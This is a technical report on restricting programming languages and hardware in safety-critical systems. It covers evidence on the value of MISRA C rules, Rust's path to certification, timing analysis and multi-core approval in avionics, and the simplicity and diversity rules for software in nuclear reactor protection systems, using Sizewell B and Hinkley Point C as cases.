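A low error rate for a whole language is little evidence of which rules are worth enforcing. Hatton checked seven commercial C packages, totalling about 135,000 lines, against MISRA C, including an engine management system, a racing car controller and a satellite communication system. From earlier measurements, he expected static analysis to find about eight genuine faults per 1,000 lines. Even assuming the MISRA rules caught all of these faults, the 1998 edition produced about 50 false warnings for each genuine fault, and the 2004 edition about 35.

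False warnings do more than waste time. To comply, a programmer has to change the code, and any change can introduce a new fault. Suppose a tool reports f genuine faults and g false ones, and each change has a probability p of adding a fault. After full compliance, the f original faults are gone but the program has (f + g)p new ones. The rules therefore make the program worse if

f/g < p/(1 − p)

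Hatton assumes that each change to the code has a 15% chance of introducing a new fault, a figure taken from a 1984 study of IBM software. If a tool gives 35 false warnings for each genuine fault, a team that acts on every warning makes 36 changes to remove one fault and adds more than five on average. To break even, the chance of introducing a fault would have to be below about 3%.

The 15% figure is probably much too high for many of these changes. It comes from attempts to correct real faults, whereas one of the noisiest rules on Hatton's list only requires braces around the body of a loop, and programmers would seldom make a mistake adding those. But the list also includes rules on converting between number types, where a hasty change could easily alter a result.

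Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested whether violations of MISRA rules predict where faults are. They studied a driver for a mobile television device made by NXP, with 91,000 lines of C. Its programmers had not used a coding standard, so the code contained many violations. Boogerd and Moonen ran a checker on 214 versions and traced each violation through the project's history. They counted a violation as a correct prediction if a programmer later changed or deleted the line while fixing a fault. A rule that picked lines at random would be correct about 17% of the time, because that is the share of all lines that were changed or deleted in fixing faults.

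The driver's code violated 72 of the standard's 141 rules. Nine of those 72 were significantly better than chance at locating faults, but 29 located none. If fixing a violation had a 15% chance of adding a fault, 61 of the 72 would not have been worth enforcing. Boogerd and Moonen concluded that following the whole standard might have made the driver less reliable.

Boogerd and Moonen then repeated the study on a more mature television component from the same company. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) reports that ten of 88 rules predicted where faults were, but only one of the ten had also predicted faults in the driver. Three of the ten concern conversions between number types, and one of these is the noisiest rule on Hatton's list, so a rule that raises many false alarms can still be useful. The two studies suggest that a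 team should choose rules to suit its own project, and Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting with a small set and adding rules that prove to be good predictors.

Defenders of MISRA C reply that the researchers misunderstood its purpose. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2019), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard*, describe it as a way to prevent errors, not to find bugs. A programmer who follows the rules from the start has no old violations to fix. Researchers also cannot tell from code written without the rules how many mistakes the rules would have prevented. Some restrictions are useful even if violating them rarely causes a fault. Recursion may never have caused a failure in any of NXP's products, but banning it allows a tool to prove that the stack is large enough.

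This is a good defence of rules that make some property provable, but a much weaker defence of rules about style. One of the noisiest rules on Hatton's list required each function to have a single exit, and programmers spent two decades rearranging functions to satisfy it. Holzmann had left it out in 2006 because returning early after an error is sometimes simpler. According to the software company Qt, MISRA C:2025 "disapplied" the rule, but the general industrial and automotive standards still encourage similar practices.

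### Features admitted under conditions

The Joint Strike Fighter rules allow object-oriented programming but limit how a class may inherit from several others. By 2003, SPARK also supported tagged types, Ada's basis for object orientation. In aviation, DO-332 sets out the extra evidence needed to certify object-oriented software.

A garbage collector automatically frees memory that a program no longer uses. Holzmann's rules exclude collectors because they often behave unpredictably. But under DO-332, a team could in principle use one if it provided evidence that, among other things, memory will not run out and allocation takes a bounded time.

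Automatic code generation has the strongest record of these techniques. German recommended it because generated code had far fewer syntax and data-flow errors, although a generator will reproduce any mistake in the engineer's model. Some coding rules exist mainly to make code readable, which matters less when engineers work on the model instead. MathWorks, which sells a widely used generator, explains that MISRA C:2023 therefore has separate categories for generated code. The project should still document the generator, its settings and any deviations from the rules.

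### Rust

Rust is a newer language with some of these restrictions built into its compiler. Each piece of data has one owner, and while one part of a program can change the data, no other part may use it. The compiler rejects programs that break these rules, which prevents hidden sharing through ordinary references and the use of memory after its release. Programmers can bypass some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe", which reviewers must examine by hand. SPARK originally had no pointers, but its designers found a way to check them, so it now allows them under similar ownership rules.

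Rust still permits recursion, heap allocation and endless loops, so a critical project needs a subset of Rust too. Rust also handles some errors only while the program is running. It normally stops a program that tries to read outside an array, whereas SPARK's tools can prove beforehand that the program will never do so. Stopping may be safe for an industrial robot, but not for an aircraft's flight controls.

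In June 2024, the Rust Foundation and ten companies formed a group to support the use of Rust in critical systems (Rust Foundation, *Announcing the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium*, 2024). A qualified compiler, Ferrocene, was already available. Its maker, Ferrous Systems, lists qualification for the strictest level of the automotive standard, ISO 26262, and for SIL 3 of the general industrial standard. The library that comes with the compiler has not reached the same levels. In December 2025, Ferrous Systems announced that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified part of Rust's core library, but only to SIL 2. A team that needs a higher level must avoid those library functions or produce more evidence about them.

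For aviation, the company offers support up to level C. Higher levels require decision coverage and MC/DC, and in 2026 the Rust Project still listed support for these among its goals for the standard compiler. Most of the interest so far seems to come from carmakers and their suppliers, whose engineers made up most of those interviewed for *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026).

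*How we developed the world's first safety-certified product written in Rust* (Albrektsen, 2026) describes an ultrasonic sensor that Sonair makes for robots and machine safety. The program runs directly on the hardware, so the developers had no operating system to certify. The sensor is an important step for Rust, but it is much simpler than a flight control system.

### Expressiveness, staff and the cost of testing

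German acknowledges that static analysis limits the choice of language and requires highly skilled staff. He also recommends popular compilers, because their many users will have found more of the errors in them. By that reasoning, a language that is easy to analyse may still be a poor choice if few people use it. Holzmann's laboratory wrote its critical code in C partly because C had many mature tools.

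Badly written restrictions add to the cost. The Shape of Code blog post *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013) criticises a list of prohibited practices from Britain's nuclear regulator. The list prohibits "complicated calculation of indexes" without defining "complicated", and it warns against two commands from 1980s home-computer BASIC. The post proposes that developers instead document the problem areas of their chosen language and how they will handle each one.

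Supporters of SPARK reply that a stricter language moves effort from testing to design. In a paper included in the Praxis brochure, Croxford of Praxis and Sutton of Lockheed cite a common estimate that verification and validation account for half the cost of developing software. Much of this goes on repeating tests after each correction, so finding mistakes before testing starts can save a lot. Lockheed reported that its programmers wrote SPARK almost as fast as ordinary Ada and needed little extra training, and that testing for the FAA cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. In one case, a week of testing had failed to locate an error that showed up within minutes of converting the code to SPARK.

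These figures come from the seller and a satisfied customer, and it is impossible to tell from them how much of the saving was due to the language. Croxford and Sutton themselves credit a combination of decisions. The C-130J team also wrote its requirements as precise tables and split the software into many simple, independent functions, which would have made testing easier in any language.

The case for choosing a subset early is stronger. German estimates that a military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, and that one person can fully prove about five lines a day against a mathematical specification. Proving all the code would take about 450 person-years. The retrospective analyses that Britain carried out cost less than $13 million per aircraft on average, under 0.4% of development costs, but German considers even this more expensive than analysing the code as programmers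 write it. Hatton's arithmetic is another reason to start early, because code that follows the rules from its first draft does not need dozens of risky changes later.

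## Predictable timing and the slow admission of multi-core processors

A limit on every loop lets a tool show that a function finishes, but a flight control program must also finish on time. If an autopilot calculates the right movement for a control surface but sends the command late, the aircraft may already need a different movement. Engineers therefore need a limit on running time, in milliseconds, which depends on the processor as well as the code. For decades they could calculate this limit because aircraft processors had a single core, the part of a chip that executes instructions. Chips with several cores made the calculation much harder, and aviation was slow to use them.

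### Three meanings of determinism

Engineers often call a predictable program deterministic, but the word can refer to its output, its timing or the order of events. A program can be predictable in one of these respects but less so in another. For example, a sorting program always returns the same list for the same input, but it may take longer when the input is badly out of order.

When programs share data, their output can depend on the order in which changes reach each core. Suppose one program stores a new altitude and then sets a flag to show that the altitude is ready. On some chips with several cores, the flag change can reach a program on another core before the new altitude does, so that program reads the old altitude. The output then changes even though both programs executed the same instructions as always.

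The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome from the preceding operations and data, within a specific period of time and with repeatability. Certification needs repeatable output because a passed test would otherwise be weak evidence of how the software will behave in flight. For timing, it mostly needs an upper limit, so a task with a deadline of 10 milliseconds may take 3 milliseconds on one run and 8 on the next. Some control calculations also assume evenly spaced readings, so they need a limit on how much the timing varies. The order of events matters only where a change could alter a result or delay it past its deadline. The FAA does not ask for one fixed order, but it expects tests to exercise the flow of data between programs and show that it is correct.

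### Finding the longest time

*Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2021) defines worst-case execution time (WCET) as the maximum time a task requires on the flight computer. In a flight control system, one slow run in a million can matter more than the average time, which most programmers try to improve.

A tool can calculate the WCET by dividing the program into short sequences of instructions, working out the longest time each could take on a particular processor, and using the loop limits to find the slowest route through the program. The hard part is usually predicting how long memory reads will take. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and reading from it can be many times faster than reading from main memory.

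Suppose each pass through the loop that adds up the fuel in eight tanks needs 5 clock cycles of arithmetic and one read from memory, which takes 2 cycles if the data is in the cache and 60 if it is not. The loop takes 56 cycles if every read comes from the cache and 520 if none does. A simple tool would have to report 520. A better one could use the fact that the eight values occupy only 16 bytes, while a typical cache fetches 64 bytes at a time. At most two reads can then come from main memory, which lowers the limit to 172 cycles, provided nothing else removes the data from the cache while the loop is running.

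The alternative is to run the program many times on the real computer, take the longest time observed and add a margin. This doesn't require an accurate model of the processor, but the tests may never produce the slowest combination of inputs and cache contents.

Interrupts add to the time under either method. An interrupt is a signal, perhaps from a data link, that makes the processor suspend its current program and run a short handler. Suppose a program needs 8 milliseconds, a handler needs 50 microseconds, and the hardware allows at most one interrupt per millisecond. Up to nine interrupts can arrive before the program finishes, so it needs up to 8.45 milliseconds. If a faulty device could send interrupts without limit, the program would have no WCET. Designers of critical systems therefore use few interrupts, limit their rate, or have the program check each device at fixed times instead.

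### Reserving time and memory

An airliner's computer often runs several programs of different assurance levels. ARINC 653, an industry specification for avionics operating systems, separates them by placing each in a partition with its own memory and time slots. A program cannot write to another partition's memory, and the operating system stops it when its slot ends, even if it has not finished.

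Here is a schedule for one core that repeats every 20 milliseconds. The figures are invented but not unusual in their proportions.

| Program | Usual time | WCET | Reserved slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 3 ms | 7 ms | 8 ms |
| Cockpit display | 4 ms | 6 ms | 7 ms |
| Maintenance log | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 8 ms | 15 ms | 18 ms |

The remaining 2 milliseconds cover switching between partitions and leave room for later additions. In a usual cycle, the processor works for 8 of the 20 milliseconds and is idle for the other 12, or 60% of the time. Of those 12 milliseconds, 7 come from the gap between usual and worst-case times and 3 from the margins in the slots.

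This saves a great deal of verification, though it looks wasteful. VanderLeest and Thompson explain that without partitions, even the maintenance log would have to meet the assurance level of the flight controls. Partitions also let a team add a program without repeating all the tests on the others. The operating system that enforces the partitions must meet the highest assurance level required of any program it separates.

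### How one core slows another

On a single core, only one partition runs at a time. Several cores can run several partitions at once, but they usually share main memory and the connections to it, and often a cache. If two cores request data from memory together, one may have to wait. A program can also push another program's data out of the shared cache. The fuel loop's limit of 172 cycles depended on the readings staying in the cache. If another core can remove them between passes, the limit goes back up to 520 cycles, and waiting for other cores' memory requests adds more.

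Giving each core a private cache does not necessarily solve the problem. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. Each core has a private cache, but anything in it must also be in the larger shared cache. So when one core pushes data out of the shared cache, the chip may also delete that data from another core's private cache.

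Testing a program alone can therefore be misleading. VanderLeest and Thompson describe a program that fits entirely in the shared cache and never uses main memory when it runs by itself. Other cores could push its data out of the cache and make it depend on main memory, so an engineer who tested it alone might wrongly conclude that congestion in main memory cannot affect it.

### How large the slowdowns are

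The measurements vary greatly with the chip and the test. The 2016 thesis *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* cites an experiment on a four-core processor in which competition for the shared cache increased a task's response time by up to 40%.

*The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) reports much larger effects on the Xilinx ZU9EG, a chip that combines processor cores with programmable logic. The researchers first timed a program that constantly reads data missing from the cache, using the same program as the source of interference. It ran 1.3 times slower than it did alone. When they timed a set of small numerical programs while the other cores filled memory with data, the worst slowdown was about 12 times. Some tests also added traffic from the programmable logic. On an NVIDIA TX2, copying memory caused more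 interference than filling it, so the worst test differed between the two chips. The researchers warn that there may be even worse patterns.

VanderLeest and Thompson cite a 300-fold slowdown, but the experimenters produced it with a program carefully tuned to attack a shared structure in the cache. Ordinary avionics software is very unlikely to do the same by accident. However, VanderLeest and Thompson also report accidentally stalling the whole operating system on a customer's eight-core computer when they ran a program on one core to create interference in the cache. The stall lasted until they stopped the program.

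These slowdowns can cancel the benefit of the extra cores. Suppose n cores each run a program, and sharing can make every program up to s times slower. An engineer who must guarantee deadlines can count on only

n/s

times the work of one core. With four cores, a slowdown of 1.4 leaves the guaranteed work of 2.9 cores, a slowdown of 3 leaves 1.3, and a slowdown of 12 leaves a third of a core. In the example schedule, a slowdown of 3 would raise the WCET of the flight control program from 7 milliseconds to 21, longer than the whole cycle.

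The formula is pessimistic because many programs use memory lightly. Designers can also reduce s by giving each program its own part of the cache, limiting its memory traffic, or scheduling two demanding programs at different times. But they have to show that these measures work, and a poorly chosen test could easily make the measures look more effective than they are, as the range from 1.3 to 12 on one chip shows.

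### From CAST-32A to official guidance

No aviation standard banned multi-core processors. DO-178C did not mention them, because it was written on the assumption that a single core would execute one instruction after another. *Multi-core Processors* (2016), from the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), points out that the standard therefore did not require applicants to show that programs running together on several cores would all have enough time. CAST brought together authorities from the Americas, Europe and Asia. It published the first version of the paper in 2014, and the 2016 revision became known as CAST-32A.

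CAST-32A was not official policy, but applicants and authorities used it in real projects. The European agency turned it into formal guidance with EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA followed in January 2024 with AC 20-193. The guidance applies when a chip has at least two active cores and the software or the chip is at level A, B or C. These are the main objectives in the American version:

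| What the applicant must do | Levels A and B | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the chip, its active cores and its software, and plan how they will share resources | Yes | Yes |
| Choose and record the chip's settings | Yes | Yes |
| Find every channel through which programs could interfere, and verify the protection against it | Yes | Optional if the programs need no partitioning |
| Show that total demand stays within the chip's capacity | Yes | No |
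| Show that every program works and finishes in time when all are running | Yes | Yes |
| Test the flow of data and control between programs | Yes | Yes |
| Detect failures in the chip and contain their effects | Yes | No |

An applicant who proves that the partitions keep programs isolated across all the cores may test each program and find its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, any program still exposed to interference must be tested and timed on the real chip with all the others running. The FAA is wary of using simulation for this, because interference arises in proprietary parts of the chip that a simulator may not reproduce accurately.

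The guidance does not cover moving programs from one core to another during operation, or simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run several programs at once. Both make ordinary computers faster. An applicant may still propose them, but must explain how the system will remain deterministic. The FAA says that industry and the authorities know too little about multithreading to offer guidance. It exempts cores that run in lock-step, executing the same program together so that the hardware can compare their results.

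The demand to find every interference channel is the hardest to satisfy. VanderLeest and Thompson argue that nobody could verify a blanket requirement for limited interference, because doing so would require testing every pattern of access to every combination of shared resources. Some chips also contain undocumented resources. The two recommend a narrower requirement to limit the effect of the channels that an analysis has identified as significant. This is practical, but its success depends on the quality of the analysis. The FAA suggests an additional "safety net", independent of the chip, to detect and contain failures, which seems sensible when so much of the chip's design is secret.

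A simple software design also shortens the list of channels. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, describes AdaCore's support software for critical programs on several cores. Each task stays on one core, and so does each interrupt. When tasks on different cores need the same data, they take turns in order of arrival. With n cores, a task waits at most

B = (n − 1)C

where C is the longest time that any task holds the data. With four cores and a C of 20 microseconds, the wait is at most 60 microseconds. The single-core and multi-core versions of the software differ in only 15 places, so a team can reuse most of the verification evidence. Ruiz acknowledges that many interference channels lie deep in the hardware, where software cannot manage them directly.

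### Switching cores off

Manufacturers were phasing out fast single-core processors while aviation was still working out how to certify multi-core ones, so many avionics companies bought multi-core chips and switched off all but one core. In *The March To Multicore Processors Continues* (Aerospace Innovations, 2026), Sam Thompson of Rapita Systems says that multi-core chips are already everywhere in civil and military aircraft, but that most have only one active core because companies want to avoid a slow and expensive certification process. His employer sells help with that process, but FlightGlobal also reported in 2021 that existing avionics did not run all their available cores.

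A single active core does not compete with the others for memory, though the applicant must still show that the inactive cores cannot disturb it. Disabling the other cores may waste less processing capacity than it appears to. If the lowest worst-case slowdown that engineers can justify for running all the cores is a factor greater than the number of cores, one core alone is guaranteed to do more work than all of them together.

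Switching cores off also leaves the option of using them later. An executive at DDC-I, which sells an avionics operating system, told Aerospace Innovations that some customers had moved to several cores by changing settings, without recompiling their programs. Certifying the change takes much more work. Under CAST-32A, activating another core meant producing a new set of software and hardware documents and, at levels A to C, meeting the multi-core objectives.

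### The first approvals

In March 2021, Transport Canada approved the PU-3000, an avionics computer made by CMC Electronics of Montreal, at level A. Aviation Today (2021) called it the first multi-core avionics computer to reach that level. CMC Electronics announced that it had met all the CAST-32A requirements and that the FAA and EASA had accepted the Canadian approval. The company had started exploring multi-core designs in 2012. In its first project, it ran only its own platform services, such as health monitoring, across several cores, because it could fully control how those services interfered with one another.

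Collins Aerospace went further in September 2024, when it announced the first FAA approval for a "fully enabled" multi-core processor (Seapower, *RTX’s Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power*, 2024). The processor, part of a cockpit display for military and civil aircraft, can use all its cores at once for software of every assurance level. The approval was a Technical Standard Order authorisation, which Wind River, the supplier of the operating system, describes as permission to manufacture a part to an FAA minimum standard.

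Collins claimed that its system has 75% more capability than a traditional single-core processor and processes data 12 times faster, but it explained neither figure. The two may measure different things, such as guaranteed work and peak speed, so the 75% is best read as a company's claim, not a measurement of what several cores add. Collins's claim to be first concerns processors with every core in use, so it does not necessarily conflict with CMC's earlier approval.

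Approved products have continued to appear. In March 2025, Garmin introduced the G3000 PRIME flight deck for smaller turbine aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Garmin debuts G3000 PRIME flight deck* reports that the system has FAA certification and multi-core processors, and ASDNews' *Garmin G3000 PRIME Unveiled As Integrated Flight Deck* (2025) repeats Garmin's claim that these processors more than double the processing power. Airbus chose a new Honeywell flight management system, which runs on a multi-core operating system from DDC-I, for the A320, A330 and A350. COTS Journal's *DDC-I’s Multicore DO-178C Deos RTOS Hosts Honeywell Flight Management System for Airbus* reports that it is planned to enter service at the end of 2026.

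### How much of the delay was due to certification?

Intel and AMD began selling dual-core processors for desktop computers in 2005. CMC's approval came 16 years later and Collins's 19 years later. Thompson estimates that about two decades passed between the first commercial multi-core processor and the first level A approval, which fits if the count starts with IBM's POWER4 server chip of 2001.

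Certification was not the only cause of this delay. Many avionics functions still run well on a single core, so suppliers had little reason to change while they could buy the older chips. According to Ruiz, suppliers began adopting multi-core processors only in the early 2010s. Counting from then, or from CMC's first studies in 2012, the delay was about nine years for the cautious use of several cores and twelve years for the use of all of them.

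The lack of official rules seems to explain little of the delay. CMC succeeded under a non-binding position paper almost three years before the FAA issued its own guidance. Producing the evidence was the bigger obstacle. Thompson says it is difficult to get confidential details from chip manufacturers and to present complex results so that a regulator can trust them. He adds that regulators do not always agree on what is acceptable. Jay Thomas of TASKING, another tool vendor, partly blames applicants, saying that some programmes have spent years investigating every theoretical form of interference without settling on a design they could certify.

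Graphics processors and other accelerators, which run most large neural networks, have the same problem on a larger scale. Thomas says interference among hundreds of graphics cores is impossible to characterise, so designers run several copies of the system to make it likely that one will answer in time. This fails if all the copies are slow at once, which could easily happen if they receive the same demanding input. Olivier Charrier of Wind River adds that accelerators often lack the partitioning hardware that processor cores now have. Most of the interest Thompson sees in flying machine learning models is at levels C and D, or still experimental.

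## Simplicity and diversity in nuclear reactor protection

A reactor protection system needs little of the processing power that multi-core chips offer. It mainly compares sensor readings with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down when a reading passes one. Because this task is simple, regulators can insist that the software be simple too. They also want a different kind of system as a backup in case the software fails.

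### Voting, and the faults that defeat it

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor on England's east coast. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, describes how its protection systems trip the reactor (shut it down automatically) when conditions reach a safety limit. They also start emergency equipment that limits the consequences of a failure.

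According to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, the main system reads quantities such as the positions of the control rods and neutron flux, which indicates how fast the chain reaction is running. It has four channels, called guardlines, and shuts down the reactor if at least two of them signal for a shutdown. One faulty channel therefore cannot cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

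Suppose each channel has a probability p of missing a real emergency, and the channels fail independently. The system then fails only if at least three channels do, which has a probability of about 4p³. Now add a probability c that a single fault silences all four at once:

P(no trip) ≈ 4p³ + c

If p is 1%, the first term is four in a million. If c is one in 10,000, the shared fault makes the system about 26 times more likely to fail, and making the individual channels more reliable hardly helps.

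Engineers call this second kind of failure a common-cause failure. Software is especially prone to it because identical copies contain identical faults. *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the US industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, explains that such a failure requires both a hidden defect and a trigger that reaches several channels at about the same time. Channels that monitor the same reactor receive nearly the same readings, so they are likely to encounter the trigger together.

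Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, give an example from aviation. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without this failure.

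### What regulators expect of the code

The common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software uses "shall" for what its members unanimously require and "should" for practices that most of them support. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is not a member, but *An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (Birla, 2026) reissues the 2022 text for the NRC, with two appendices to help NRC staff use it when they revise US guidance. A 2024 revision appeared online in January 2026 as the task force's *Common position* (2026).

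These are some of the 2022 rules for the most critical software:

| Feature | Wording | Exception in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes its own instructions | "shall be prohibited" | None |
| Jumps to a destination that the program calculates | "shall be prohibited" | None |
| Requests for memory while running | "shall be prohibited" | None |
| Recursion | "shall be avoided" | If it produces simpler code than other means |
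| Interrupts | "shall be avoided" | If they simplify the program significantly; their use must then be proven correct |
| Floating-point arithmetic | fixed-point "shall" be used instead | If floating-point can be shown to contribute to safety |
| Jumps out of a loop | "should be avoided" | To handle errors |
| Global variables in subroutines | "should be avoided" | None |
| Compiler optimisation | "should be avoided" | Any that is used "shall be provably correct" |

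The nuclear rules forbid many features by name, while DO-178C forbids almost none. Several of the nuclear bans allow exceptions if the developer can produce evidence. For instance, a team may use recursion if it can show that the alternatives are more complicated. The aim is code that runs "in a direct and fixed sequence pattern" as far as possible, so that a reviewer or a tool can follow it.

Some of the prohibitions seem too broad. The task force prohibits "dynamic computation of indexes" for arrays without defining the phrase. Read strictly, it could forbid even the loop that added up the fuel in eight tanks, because the loop's index changes on every pass. Yet a tool can easily prove that loop safe. The task force also requires every subroutine to return from only one point, a rule that MISRA C disapplied three years later.

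The common position draws on IEC 60880, the international standard for Category A software. Its first edition, in 1986, interpreted the safety principles of hard-wired systems for computers. The second edition, in 2006, added material on common-cause failure, software tools and existing software. SIST's *Nuclear power plants* (2010), the Slovenian edition, says in its introduction that the standard emphasises principles over particular technologies so that assessors can judge new techniques as they appear. An annex gives detailed recommendations for writing code. The task force lets developers depart from these if they can justify each exception, but says they must follow the task force's own coding rules "under all circumstances".

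The task force also wants the design as a whole to be simple, with software carrying as little information as possible from one operating cycle to the next. A program that stores nothing between cycles responds only to the current readings, so a tester can concentrate on those. If the program stores data from the last ten cycles, the tester also has to consider how the readings reached their present values.

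Less critical components must be kept separate so that their failures cannot spread to more critical ones. When one computer performs several functions, the strictest requirements should apply to all its software unless the developer can demonstrate that the functions are independent. Even a program that only loads calibration data must normally meet the same standard as the protection system that uses the data. Designers therefore have a strong reason to leave nonessential functions out of the protection computer.

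However, purchased equipment can contain extra software. The task force describes a "smart" sensor, one with its own processor, that contained 16,000 lines of code for measuring and another 100,000 for communicating over a standard industrial network. A supplier may replace a conventional sensor with a smart one without the customer noticing, so the plant's purchasing procedures have to detect the change.

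### How reliable can anyone claim the software to be?

The task force says regulators must treat "with extreme caution" any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can just about support a claim at that limit, but the tests must resemble real emergencies. Testers can't safely stage emergencies at a working plant, so they have to simulate them and show that the simulation is accurate.

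The task force forbids developers from claiming a better reliability figure by multiplying the failure rates of separate systems. By that calculation, four systems that each fail once in ten demands would all fail together only once in 10,000. The task force also requires software of the highest possible quality in every system. Developers may not use diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways, to make up for missing evidence about the individual systems.

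The failure probabilities of two systems can be multiplied only if the systems fail independently. If one fails with probability p₁ and the other with p₂, the probability that both fail on the same demand can be anywhere from almost zero to the smaller of the two. With p₁ = 10⁻⁴ and p₂ = 10⁻³, independence would give 10⁻⁷, but the true figure could be as high as 10⁻⁴, which is 1,000 times greater. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that claims of extremely high reliability "are not believable" if they assume that two diverse software systems fail completely independently.

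Experiments support their caution. Ashmore and colleagues describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. The programs shared more faults than they would have if the students had made mistakes independently. Van der Meulen and Revilla later examined over 36,000 programs from a website that sets programming problems, and found that combining versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. That is discouraging for nuclear software, where each version should already be very reliable. But students and hobbyists wrote these programs, and professionals working to a strict standard might make different mistakes.

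Using separate programming teams also does not correct a mistake in the requirements they share. The task force therefore requires functional diversity "whenever possible". For example, one system might trip the reactor on high temperature and the other on high pressure, using different sensors and calculations. If one system is a computer, the task force recommends, but does not require, considering a simple non-computer system for the other.

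### Sizewell B

Sizewell B had this arrangement long before the common position existed. Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record, reports a minister's statement that the reactor would have a computer-based primary protection system for all faults and a non-computerised secondary system for "the less unlikely faults". The secondary system used established British technology, according to Hansard (1991).

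A back-up system matters most for common faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of fault occurs every year and another once in 10,000 years, and that the computer fails once in 10,000 demands. The common fault would then go unprotected about once in 10,000 years, and the rare one about once in 100 million. Adding a back-up that fails once in 1,000 demands would leave the common fault unprotected only about once in 10 million years, provided the two systems fail independently. Independence is easier to defend when one system contains no software, although an error in the plant's safety analysis may still affect both.

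Shape of Code quotes a verification report that puts the primary system's protection software at about 100,000 unique lines, not counting comments or the software for automatic testing and communications. A typical processor held between 10,000 and 40,000 lines, about half of them functions common to several processors. Each guardline also used about 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. An error in that data could be as serious as one in the program, for example if it set a trip limit too high.

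The task is simple to describe, but the program was far too long for one person to review closely, partly because the system did more than compare single readings with limits. According to Wilson, it also calculated the local power density and how close the core was to overheating, and checked for misaligned control rods.

The nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the whole protection system. Hansard (1990) reports that in November 1990 the operator was still testing a prototype of the computer system and planned to load fuel in December 1993. The inspectorate published what it required of the software, and in Hansard a minister cited this as evidence of its openness. The public was still worried. By January 1993 the government had received about 300 pre-printed postcards on the subject and six letters from members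 of Parliament passing on what constituents had written, according to Hansard (1993).

The main technical dispute was about how low a failure probability anyone could claim for the software. Part of the response was to analyse the finished code with MALPAS, the British static analysis tool. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020), analysts first translate the program into an intermediate language, by hand or automatically, and MALPAS then examines different aspects of its correctness. An error in translation or by the compiler could hide a fault. Ward cites a 1992 paper in which two Nuclear Electric engineers addressed the risk of compiler errors by demonstrating that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code.

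This work greatly strengthened the case that the program met its specification. It could not settle the dispute, because analysing the code does not produce a failure probability, and the specification might be wrong. Assessors had to combine the analysis with test results and evidence about the development process, and reasonable experts could weigh these differently.

A few years later, Littlewood and colleagues reported to the government's nuclear safety advisers that it had often been difficult and expensive to show, before a plant was licensed, that its software would be dependable enough. They asked the organisations involved at Sizewell B to record the experience "whilst the collective memory remains fresh". They also recommended that safety cases should not require more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate. On their advice, a designer who needs more reliability than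 that has to get it from another part of the plant, such as the secondary system.

### Hinkley Point C

The two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C, in south-west England, use a French design, the EPR. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's present regulator, raised significant concerns about how the design arranged its control and protection systems. According to ONR, the designers, EDF and AREVA, responded by lowering the reliability they claimed for the computers and adding a non-computerised safety system. They also made a network link from the protection system one-way, so that the equipment at the other end could not send anything back. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* names TELEPERM XS as the platform for the computerised protection system and UNICORN as the platform for the non-computerised one.

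British regulators look for two kinds of evidence about such software. The guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) calls them production excellence, which concerns how well the developers did their work, and confidence building, which comes from independent checks on the result. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to analyse Hinkley Point C's protection software with MALPAS. Modern Power Systems reported that this would be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool. Analysts had also used MALPAS at the Temelín plant in the Czech Republic. Atkins planned to do a trial analysis first to settle the methods.

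The proof could miss an error made before coding. In 2021 the operator changed the tool that turns the protection system's requirements into detailed logic. ONR held seven meetings about the change and agreed to it, then inspected the evidence for the new tool in October 2022 (ONR, 2022). The task force prefers code generated by a validated tool to code written by hand, but it requires further review of generated code unless the developer provides a special justification.

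### Logic chips and hard-wired back-ups

Some designers have tried to avoid conventional software by using programmable logic devices, which are chips whose internal connections an engineer can configure for a particular function. A simple one needs no operating system and can evaluate many conditions in parallel, which removes some scheduling and interrupt problems. The task force acknowledges that designers may choose these chips to avoid some of the verification difficulties and security weaknesses of microprocessors.

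It argues that this does not make the chips just hardware. Engineers describe the logic in a programming-like language, and tools turn that description into a network of components, assign the components to places on the chip, and produce a file that configures the chip. The file's format is usually secret, so a developer cannot easily check that the file matches the design. The design tools are complex, and their vendors do not offer versions certified for nuclear safety. An engineer can even build a microprocessor inside the chip, and then all the rules for ordinary software have to be considered again. A logic chip is a good choice if it keeps the function simple, but not if the designer uses it mainly to avoid the software rules.

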